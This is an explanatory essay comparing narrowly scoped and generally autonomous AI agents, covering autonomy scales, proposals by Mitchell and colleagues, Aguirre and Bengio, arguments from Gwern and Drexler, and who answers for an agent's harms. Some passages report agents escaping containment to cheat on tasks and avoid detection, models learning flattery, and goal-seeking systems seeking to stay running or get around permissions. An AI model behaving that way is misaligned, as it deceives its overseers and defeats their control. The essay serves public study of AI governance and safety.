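# Narrow Tasks or General Autonomy for AI Agents, and Who Answers When Human Control Is Removed

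## What AI agents are, and how autonomy differs from generality

An AI agent is a software system that makes its own plan for reaching a goal and carries it out in steps, usually by calling tools, which are other programs that search the web, edit a file, send an email or move money. Most current agents run on a large language model, the same kind of system behind chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to use as they choose, an agent takes actions itself, and those actions can affect people who have never dealt with it.

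Researchers and companies disagree about how to use AI agents. Some would confine each agent to a narrow task, under rules, where people can watch it and stop it. Others would let agents act on their own across many kinds of work. The choice bears on the question of who answers for the result when an agent does harm and no person approved the step that caused it. These issues are hard to discuss without defining terms, because people use "agent" and "autonomous" in several senses.

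### An agent at work

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for one of its models, lists everyday jobs such as filling out online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. At a small plumbing firm that uses an agent for such work, the office manager might type that Dan is ill on Thursday and ask the agent to move his visits and tell the customers.

The model first writes a plan: find Dan's visits, look up each customer, find free slots, write to the customers, update the calendar. It then produces structured text that names a tool and its settings, here the calendar search with Dan's name and Thursday's date. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so ordinary software around it reads that text, runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The search returns four visits. The model next calls up the customer records, and one record includes a note that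 the customer has no heating and a baby at home. A good agent would now change its plan and give that visit to another plumber on the same day. The cycle of calls and results continues until the model's output marks the job as finished.

Nobody at the firm wrote that sequence of steps in advance. The firm gave the agent permissions, meaning the passwords or access tokens that open the calendar, the records and the mailbox. These work whatever the agent's instructions are. The firm may also have set a scope, which is the tasks, data, tools and spending it allows the agent.

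Definitions of an AI agent differ mainly in how much they include. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define an agent as software that can make plans to fit its context, in settings where the same action does not always have the same result. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook used a much broader definition, counting anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would seem to include a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, and identify four properties that come in degrees: autonomy, efficacy (how far the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. At the low end, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point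 out that researchers do not usually call an image classifier an agent, since it only predicts and sorts.

"Agentic AI" is a looser term. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses it for systems of several coordinated agents that divide up complex objectives and pursue them over long periods with little supervision. But Mitchell and colleagues describe "agentic levels" in single systems.

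### Two scales of autonomy

Autonomy here means how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, quotes Russell and Norvig using an older sense of the word, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own perception and learning. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, would be highly autonomous in that sense even if a person had to approve every move.

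Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, grade systems by how much the model controls what the program does. Their five levels are listed below, with the plumbing firm added as an example.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still control | At the plumbing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | The program displays a summary of a customer's email |
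| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | How each path works | The model labels the email "reschedule" or "complaint", and the matching routine runs |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions run | A fixed routine moves a visit, and the model supplies the new date |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | The agent handles Dan's Thursday from start to finish |
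| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing | The agent has no tool for texting customers, so it writes one and uses it |

By the multi-step level, people control only which tools the agent can use. This still limits the agent. If the firm never connects a payment tool, the agent cannot issue refunds, whatever it plans. The limit is weaker at the top level, because the model can write the missing tool. Mitchell and colleagues base their case against fully autonomous agents on this loss of control.

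The boundaries between levels are less clear than the table suggests. Mitchell and colleagues describe the tool-call level as one where people choose the functions, but their code sample for it lets the model choose both the tool and its settings. The top level is more ambiguous, because their table includes any model that creates and runs new code, while their text reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that do so beyond predefined constraints. A coding agent that writes and runs scripts, often on a sealed-off test machine, is therefore fully autonomous by the table's definition but probably not by the text's.

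Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from the agent's capabilities. To illustrate this, they vary only the user's role and keep the model, the tools (web browsing, code execution, document writing and screen control) and the request the same. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

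As an *operator*, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code, but executes nothing without the user's approval. As a *collaborator*, the user edits the agent's draft plan and splits the work with it. In this example, the user hands over the reading, keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.

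A user acting as a *consultant* may have no means of taking over from the agent. The agent plans and executes, and the user answers its questions, comments on its findings, pauses it or requests changes. An *approver* sees the plan, but the agent does not wait for comments. It returns to the user only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve, or when an action needs consent, which it requests through an approval prompt. Examples include a login page, a missing access key and the format of the final report. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

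The two scales can rate the same agent differently. Feng and colleagues' example agent can execute code at all five of their levels, so Mitchell and colleagues might place it at the top of their scale even while a user is still commenting on every draft. Conversely, Feng and colleagues describe an agent that has only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision, which they would consider highly autonomous though it can do very little. Mitchell and colleagues' scale seems more useful for working out what an agent could do, and Feng and colleagues' for working out whether anyone is in a position to prevent it.

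Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so the approver of one agent's actions may be another agent. To measure autonomy, they propose that an evaluator run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeds alone gets the observer level. But how much help an agent needs seems to reflect its capability more than how its developers chose to run it, and the scale was meant to keep those two separate.

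### Autonomy and generality

An agent's generality is the range of tasks and settings it can work in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality separately from autonomy, each on a scale from 0 to 5. They adapt their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving vehicles. A system at level 0 acts only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates, and a system at level 5 performs all tasks without oversight. Their generality scale runs from a system that can do nothing in any domain, through one that has mastered a single game, to one that can perform the entire range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets a 3 for autonomy and a 1 for generality.

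Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) treats intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks, as a third property, separate from autonomy and generality. A system can then be highly intelligent but narrow, or general but in constant need of oversight. Leaving intelligence aside, autonomy and generality give four combinations.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures for researchers to use | A chatbot that answers questions on almost any subject and takes no action |
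| **High autonomy** | A Waymo driverless taxi | A computer-using agent such as GPT-6 Astra, working through a long job alone |

The driverless taxi is the clearest case of autonomy without generality. A passenger supplies the destination and the car does the rest of the driving, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as rearranging someone's schedule. Chai and Railton explain that the car needs this autonomy because no taxi service could work if riders had to specify every action, and a car avoiding an accident has no time to consult a human controller. Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to the state regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

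The chatbot is the opposite case. It can discuss plumbing, contract law and Portuguese verbs, but somebody else has to act on the answer. If the same model is given a browser, a mailbox and permission to continue without prompting, it moves down a row in the table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that an agent's profile can vary hugely with its tools and environment while the underlying language model stays the same. AlphaFold is not an agent by most definitions, and it is in the table mainly to show that a very useful system can be neither autonomous nor general.

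A system can be narrow because of its design or because of the limits its users set. AlphaFold is narrow by design, so no change of permissions would let it write to a customer. The plumbing firm's agent probably runs on a general model and is narrow only because the firm gave it one job and three tools. The firm could widen the agent's role in a minute by giving it a password to another system.

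### What agents can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can finish. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the measure uses the time a human expert needs for a task as its difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. On software tasks, the time horizon was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed the human times for them.

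METR updated its results on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes.

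Results are weaker where no program can check the answer. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

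Agents may handle much shorter tasks at work than in benchmark tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from models' benchmark scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they rely on extrapolation and compare rather different kinds of task. Still, a week-long benchmark horizon is weak evidence that an agent can be left to work alone in an office for a week.

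### The parties behind an agent

An agent's action usually involves several parties. The *model developer* trains the model. The *product builder* adds tools, standing instructions and an interface. In the plumbing example, this would be a company that sells scheduling software. The *deployer* is the plumbing firm, which put the agent to work and gave it permissions. The *user* is the office manager who made the request. The *affected outsider* is the customer with no heating, who may not know that an agent was involved. One party can fill several roles. For example, OpenAI both trains GPT-6 Astra and sells it inside ChatGPT, and a person who runs an agent on a home computer is both deployer and user.

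Suppose the agent overlooks the note about the baby and moves that visit to the following week. Accountability is the duty to explain to the customer, a regulator or a court how this happened, and to bear the consequences. A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame for the mistake, which depends on what they knew and could have done. Liability is a legal duty to pay for the harm or suffer a penalty. A firm can be liable for compensation even if none of its staff deserves blame. Someone can also deserve blame for a careless instruction that no law penalises.

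## The case for keeping agents to narrow tasks

The plumbing firm's agent could not have delayed the urgent visit if someone had checked the new schedule first, or if the firm had never let the agent change bookings. Restrictions like these make it easier to say who answers for an agent, because they keep a person in a position to prevent the harm. Three proposals from 2025 would restrict AI on a much larger scale. One would limit how far an agent acts alone, another would limit how many powerful properties a system combines, and the third calls for building systems that pursue no goals.

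### Stopping short of full autonomy

The argument that Mitchell and colleagues make against fully autonomous agents goes roughly as follows:

1. The more control people hand to an agent, the more risks they run, including the risk of loss of life.
2. An agent that writes and runs its own code outside limits set in advance can override whatever control people have kept.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against this.
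4. So nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Semi-autonomous ones, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

To support the first claim, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they bring, from sources including industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles. From the recurring selling points, they identified 14 values for which the sources described a benefit, a risk or both. They then reasoned about how increasing autonomy would affect each value.

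They mark the risk as rising with autonomy for nine of the values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. The reasoning is usually simple. An agent with access to a bank account, so that it can buy things for its user, can also drain the account. An outsider who hijacks an agent can make it send out confidential data, then use the data to damage the user's finances or find further victims. (The rating for humanlikeness looks odd, since the explanation says only that its benefits and risks are present at every level.)

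Autonomy could help or hurt the other five values, which are assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. If an agent is accurate, it saves more time the more it does alone. Otherwise, somebody has to find and fix a tangle of errors.

This is an analysis of values, and it does not measure harm. Mitchell and colleagues did not count incidents at each level of autonomy or compare their severity. The tally of nine against five depends on how one divides the list, since privacy and security could easily have been one entry, so it is not a score. The analysis also does not compare agents with the people who would otherwise do the work, who make mistakes and leak data too. The claim that risk rises with autonomy is still plausible, since an agent with more options has more ways to go wrong, but the analysis cannot show how steeply risk rises.

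Even if risk rose steadily with autonomy, that would not establish where to draw the line, because it would count against the multi-step agents that Mitchell and colleagues accept as well as the fully autonomous ones they reject. They draw the line at full autonomy mainly because an agent that can write its own code can create security breaches that its developers did not foresee.

The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is the weakest part of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues themselves say that each higher level of autonomy gives users more kinds of assistance, so the claim can only be about the final step, to full autonomy. But that step has obvious uses, since an agent that can write a missing tool can finish jobs it would otherwise have to abandon.

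The main historical example in the case for narrow tasks is a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. The example also supports a slightly different conclusion, that a person should stand between a computer's output and any action whose effects nobody can reasonably undo. It is weak evidence for restricting agents that write code. A simple router connected to a missile launcher would be far more dangerous than a coding agent on a sealed-off test machine, yet the router sits three levels lower on the autonomy scale.

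Coding agents that write and run programs are now in common use, so a ban on everything in the top level would take away tools that many people rely on. That leaves the narrower version, which would ban only code that runs "beyond predefined constraints". An agent could then write any program inside an environment whose limits it cannot change. This fits the practical measures Mitchell and colleagues request, including reliable ways to override an agent and new methods for verifying that it stays within its limits.

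The proposal then depends on whether such limits hold, and events in 2026 gave some reason to doubt that they do. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who directs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, worries most about systems that combine high autonomy with high generality and high intelligence.

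Generality, autonomy and intelligence each make a system harder to control in a different way. A chess program may make moves that no person could predict, but it will only play chess. A general system can also do kinds of things that people didn't expect. If it is autonomous, it may take an unexpected action that nobody reviewed. If it is more intelligent than the people in charge, they may be unable to anticipate its actions, just as people who can't beat a top chess program can't predict its moves.

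Aguirre's case can be put in four steps:

1. People could not reliably predict or control a system that matched or exceeded top human experts in all three properties, and such a system could replace people wholesale.
2. Systems that lack at least one of the properties pose risks that ordinary institutions can probably manage.
3. Those systems can provide almost everything people want from AI.
4. So governments should prevent the full combination, and developers should build the other systems instead.

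Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for the systems he thinks developers should build. The easiest to manage, such as a bot that bids in auctions or a small language model, have only one of the three properties. Systems with two, such as a smart, general "oracle" that answers questions but takes no action, are more useful and need more care. Developers could also combine several components into a larger tool, as long as people can follow what the components pass to each other and no single component comes close to having all three properties.

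Tool AI must also be controllable, which for Aguirre means that people make the key decisions and that any autonomy comes with a guarantee limiting what the system can do. A guarantee here means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. In 2025 such proofs were feasible for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre expected AI proof software to make them feasible for much more complex ones.

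The rules he proposes get stricter as the properties combine. They rely on safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

| The system is strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent safety audits |
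| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Any model above a cap on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The cap would be 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use, until an international agreement raised it. Aguirre thinks regulation would take years, so he would change liability first. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would pay for any harm without the victim having to prove fault, which would make this dangerous combination more expensive to build. Ordinary fault-based liability would apply if developers showed that a system was weak, narrow, passive, low in computing power or reliably controllable.

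A firm cannot meet these conditions just by giving a general agent a narrow job. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one with a fixed, limited range of tasks that it was "specifically designed and trained for", and a passive system as one that stays largely unable to act alone even after modest modification. The plumbing firm's agent fails both tests because only its permissions keep it narrow. The firm's best chance of meeting the conditions would be to prove that the agent is reliably controllable. Aguirre's standard is stricter than what Mitchell and colleagues ask for, but it makes sense if the worry is what a system could easily become.

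It also means that some products already on sale may belong in the table's fourth row. GPT-6 Astra works through long computer jobs alone and handles many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. It is less clear whether it meets the condition for intelligence, because Aguirre's threshold for a general system is expert-level performance across a broad range of tasks, and current models are much better at some kinds of work than at others. A regulator would have to decide whether a system meets that threshold, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that theirs falls just short.

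A more basic difficulty, which Aguirre concedes in a note, is that strongly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others. He adds that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be deliberately poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would be less useful to customers, and a competitor could leave out the restriction.

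Some systems are also dangerous without a combination of strong properties. Aguirre gives the example of an expert virology AI, which he would put in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. So the number of strong properties is at best a rough guide to risk, and regulators would need a separate list of hazardous subjects.

The computing cap may not stay effective for long either. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at the same rate, in about two and a half years a developer could match today's capped model with a tenth of the computation.

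Aguirre argues that researchers mostly need powerful tools, and notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He admits that cures would come more slowly without fully general systems and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people can build such systems later, once they know how to do it safely, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. This argument is persuasive if the chance of catastrophe is substantial and everyone waits. Advocates of general autonomy dispute both conditions and also argue that agents will outcompete tools in the market.

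### A predictor with no goals

Bengio would change how developers train AI in the first place. He launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, contains the original proposal, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop it into a formal argument. In outline:

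1. Developers train today's leading models to imitate people and then reward them for approval and results. This can give the models goals that nobody specified.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system a use for staying in operation and gaining resources.
3. A system can predict the world, including the behaviour of agents, without having goals of its own.
4. So developers should build such a system, use it for research, and have it vet what agents do.

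Bengio traces the first step to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text written by people with goals, and so pick up patterns that carry those goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the model goes on behaving as if the rewards were still coming. For example, models learn to flatter because raters often prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. Bengio offers this as a hypothesis about the incidents of 2026. It fits them fairly well, but a plausible explanation of how a model came to misbehave is weaker evidence than an experiment showing that its behaviour changes when the training does.

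Scientist AI would differ from current models in four main ways.

Software would rewrite most of the training data as a record of who said what. "Red is the best colour" would become a statement that a particular person said so. Only things like measurements and proofs, and hypotheses that the system has to judge, would appear as plain factual statements. The system would treat a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence about what people write, and would have no reason to copy the robot.

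The system would estimate the Bayesian posterior P(y | x, D), the probability that a statement y is true in a situation x, given the system's starting assumptions and its whole dataset D. A second component, the Explainer, would propose intermediate hypotheses to help estimate this probability, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. People could inspect these hypotheses.

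Scientist AI's training would never reward it for what happens after it releases a prediction, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. A forecast that a bank will fail could make depositors panic and cause the failure, so a system trained on the accuracy of its released forecasts could learn to cause the events it predicts. Scientist AI would learn only from a dataset fixed in advance, and its developers could not choose between versions by comparing how well they did after release.

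**The guardrail.** Before releasing an answer, separate software would ask the predictor how much the release would raise the chance of some specified harm H. It would compare log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

increase = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

If the increase reached a set threshold, the software would withhold the answer. For example, a rise in the chance of harm from 1% to 3% is an increase of about 1.1. The same check could block an agent's proposed action.

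This assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. The plumbing firm is one of them, because if the guardrail blocks every change to Dan's schedule while he is ill, nobody visits the house with no heating.

The main safety result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of H above an agreed limit even with the guardrail in place:

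probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before any training, the possible predictors can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

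Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with the predictor as its guardrail. The predictor would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors may not be independent, because a predictor that had somehow acquired a harmful goal could make all 10,000 for the same reason.

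They reply that such a goal would have to arise by accident, since training never pushes towards it, and that it would tend to show up in the Explainer's hypotheses or in a damaging pattern of errors. This seems reasonable, but the proof assumes a limit on C. In practice, nobody can compute C or R directly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

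The argument also covers only the predictor's own hidden goals. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. The last is a large gap, because someone could write a short program that queries the predictor for the action that would most increase sales, carries it out and repeats. The system would then pursue a goal even though the predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues would require explicit, audited rules for any such program, and LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

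In late 2026, Scientist AI is still a research project. The July paper lists what the software for rewriting data must achieve, but it gives no finished algorithm and leaves testing to future work. Its claims about accuracy describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. LawZero's statement that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" is therefore a prediction about a system that nobody has yet shown to work at scale. One paper on LawZero's research page does report experiments, but on existing language models, which could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity.

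The project has money and political support. Philanthropic backers gave LawZero $40 million at its launch, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), which says researchers are still building the system. Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026) reports that the Canadian government signed a letter of intent in February to support LawZero, which plans to grow to more than 200 staff.

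### Autonomy, breadth or goals

All three proposals would rule out a superhuman general agent that acts without any human control, but they differ more on ordinary systems. The table shows how each would probably apply to three examples.

| System | Mitchell and colleagues | Aguirre | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert-level general chatbot with no tools | Little concern about autonomy, since people decide what to do with its answers | Registration, audits and a safety case, since it is strong in two properties | A concern, since training for approval can produce flattery and hidden goals |
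| A driverless taxi | Acceptable while it stays within limits that people set | Existing vehicle regulation, with no extra liability | Less of a concern than a general agent, though it still acts towards a goal |
| The plumbing firm's agent | Acceptable with human oversight | Too general to count as narrow, whatever its job | In need of an independent guardrail, since its model may have goals of its own |

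Mitchell and colleagues do not object to breadth itself, but they say people should always keep some control over artificial general intelligence if anyone builds it. Aguirre accepts a good deal of autonomy in a narrow system like the taxi. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that is broad and highly intelligent. LawZero says it plans to pursue intelligence while limiting a system's goals and its means of acting.

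Much of the disagreement depends on whether training gives models goals of their own. If it does, permissions and approval prompts have to withstand a system that looks for ways around them, more skilfully with each new model. If agents mostly make mistakes instead, the same restrictions should prevent a lot of harm with little downside. Aguirre's position depends less on the answer, because he thinks many of the dangers, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, would remain even if AI reliably did what its owners wanted.

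The proposals also assign the work to different people. The plumbing firm can decide today which tools its agent gets and which messages need the office manager's approval. It has no say in how general the underlying model is or what its training rewarded, because the model developer made those choices before the firm bought the agent.

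## The case for general autonomy

Restricting an agent can cause delays. If Dan rings in sick at six in the morning and the plumbing firm's agent may not change bookings without approval, four customers wait until the office manager reaches a desk. Advocates of general autonomy think delays like this add up, and that companies which avoid them will outcompete those which accept them. Some also think human involvement often makes the result worse.

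### Why tools tend to become agents

Holden Karnofsky distinguished between two kinds of software, tools and agents. Both work out which action would score best, but a tool shows the answer to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky expected tools to be extremely useful and far safer. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that agents would outcompete tools, because tools would be slowed down by waiting for people and would be less intelligent.

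The point about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If the software in a process became infinitely fast and the people in it did not, then:

largest possible speed-up = total time ÷ time that people take

The temptation to remove the person grows as models improve, because the human check takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose the plumbing firm's agent takes four minutes to rebuild Thursday's schedule and the office manager takes another four to check it. If the check stays, a better agent can at most double the job's speed. Removing the check would also double the speed with today's agent. But if a better model does its part in 30 seconds, removing the check cuts the job from four and a half minutes to 30 seconds, making it nine times as fast.

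Four minutes matter far more to a high-frequency trading firm than to a plumber. Gwern notes that such trading firms cannot have many people in the loop, which is why losses could mount at Knight Capital before anyone understood what its software was doing. That is good evidence of competitive pressure to take people out of the loop, and also of what can happen to a firm that does so.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that the need for speed will push people out of decisions like missile guidance and trading. He thinks strategic decisions are different, because their quality matters more than their speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. This seems right for a decision like whether to open a second depot. It helps less with the thousands of small choices in ordinary work that aren't strategic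 but can still cause harm, such as leaving a baby in a cold house.

People can also become the weakest part of a team. In advanced chess, where a person plays with a program's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing and people picked among its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Chess is unusual, though, because the board gives the program all the relevant information. In office work, an agent may lack information that the manager remembers, such as a phone call that was never entered in the customer records.

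Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system that chooses what to learn from needs much less data. In a toy problem, examples on a scale from 0 to 1 are labelled "no" below a hidden cut-off and "yes" above it. Locating the cut-off to within 0.001 takes roughly a thousand random examples. A system that picks its own examples needs about ten, because it can test the midpoint, discard half the scale and repeat. In general, the number of examples falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

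Similar choices arise at every level of a system's design, such as which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. It went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which led it to positions that were not in its human data. Chai and Railton make the same point about its successor AlphaZero, whose play improved as its developers removed human input.

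Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, since it can always decline to act and just give an answer, and that it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares only performance, but an agent that matches a tool on every task can still do harm that the tool could not.

Many of Gwern's examples don't require freedom to act in the outside world. A model can select its training data or play a million games against itself in a laboratory, and its developers can then sell it as an adviser that takes no action. AlphaGo could lose those games without harming anyone, but a plumbing firm's agent could not fail that often without driving away customers. The argument therefore gives developers a strong reason to train systems as agents, but gives customers a weaker reason to deploy them as agents.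 It does count against Bengio's Scientist AI, which would learn from a dataset that its developers fix in advance. It is also awkward for anyone who shares Bengio's wider worry, because he suspects that training on results gives models goals of their own.

### General ability from narrow services

Drexler wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, largely to challenge the assumption that advanced AI will take the form of a single powerful agent. He calls his alternative comprehensive AI services. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. A customer who needs something new only has to have a way to get a new service built. AI can also provide each step of building it as a service, such as interpreting the request, proposing designs, testing them and monitoring the result. A collection of services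 that includes one for building new services could then do whatever a general agent could do, with each part still bounded.

His clearest example is translation. A translation system might have superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry and still do nothing except turn one text into another. Medical research is a harder case. People would use separate systems to model cells, run experiments and criticise proposals, instead of telling one agent to cure cancer and hoping that it does not steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Doctors, patients and regulators would keep their usual roles.

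Drexler thinks this arrangement would be safer because developers could test components separately, commission rival designs and have independent systems look for flaws. He adds that components optimised for one job "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". He concludes that nobody has a compelling practical reason to build a self-modifying general agent.

Drexler expected broad systems to consist of many specialised components, each trained separately. But one language model can now translate, write code and reschedule plumbers, so it has the spare capacity he expected optimisation to remove. His account fits better at the level of products. Chai and Railton describe teams of specialised agents as a prominent direction of research, and they note that specialists often remain more accurate in their own fields.

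Suppose the plumbing firm buys four agents, for bookings, invoices, parts and email, and adds a fifth to coordinate them. The owner tells the coordinator to keep the business running for two weeks. Each of the four still has one job, but together they can read a customer's address, spend money and write to anyone, and an email that fools one of them might now lead another to make a payment.

The coordinator mostly determines whether the whole system is still narrow. If the coordinator is a fixed routine that passes anything labelled "invoice" to the invoice agent, the system can do only four jobs. If it plans freely and can commission a fifth agent, the system's range has no fixed limit, and calling it narrow would be misleading. A coordinator that runs on a model like GPT-6 Astra would probably also fail Aguirre's condition for combined tools, that no component comes close to combining high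 autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Drexler would not dispute this. He writes that the "C" in comprehensive AI services is effectively equivalent to the "G" in artificial general intelligence, and that a full set of services would include one that coordinates the others behind a seamless interface. He claims that a general system made of parts people can inspect is safer than a general agent built as a single piece. That is plausible, but he also warns that coupled services could develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Chai and Railton also point out that interactions between agents can have effects that never appear when testers examine each agent alone. Testing each service separately is one of the main attractions of the services model, but it would miss those effects.

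### What people gain by delegating

If each agent needs five minutes of a supervisor's attention per hour, one person can oversee twelve agents, and a firm that wants to run sixty needs five supervisors, unless automated review handles some of the approval prompts. Plenty of useful work is not worth that expense, such as checking every supplier's bill for small overcharges or testing old software for faults each night. If these jobs require a supervisor, they will probably not get done, so the fair comparison is between an imperfect agent and leaving the work undone.

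A general agent is most useful to people who cannot use a screen or keyboard. Someone who has lost the use of their hands could ask it aloud to renew a prescription, dispute a bill and book a taxi, and it would deal with all three websites, even if they were badly designed. A narrow agent would help only with the sites its developers had prepared for. This supports generality more than autonomy, since the agent can read out what it is about to do and wait for a spoken yes. But a blind user may have no easy way to check that the summary is accurate, so approval protects them less than it protects a sighted user.

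Businesses already delegate a good deal of digital work to AI agents. Chai and Railton say that agents that write code, browse the web or operate a computer are among the most commercially mature, and that companies use them in software engineering, research and office work. They cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents. "Exploring" can mean very little, so the survey is better evidence of interest than of how much work agents do.

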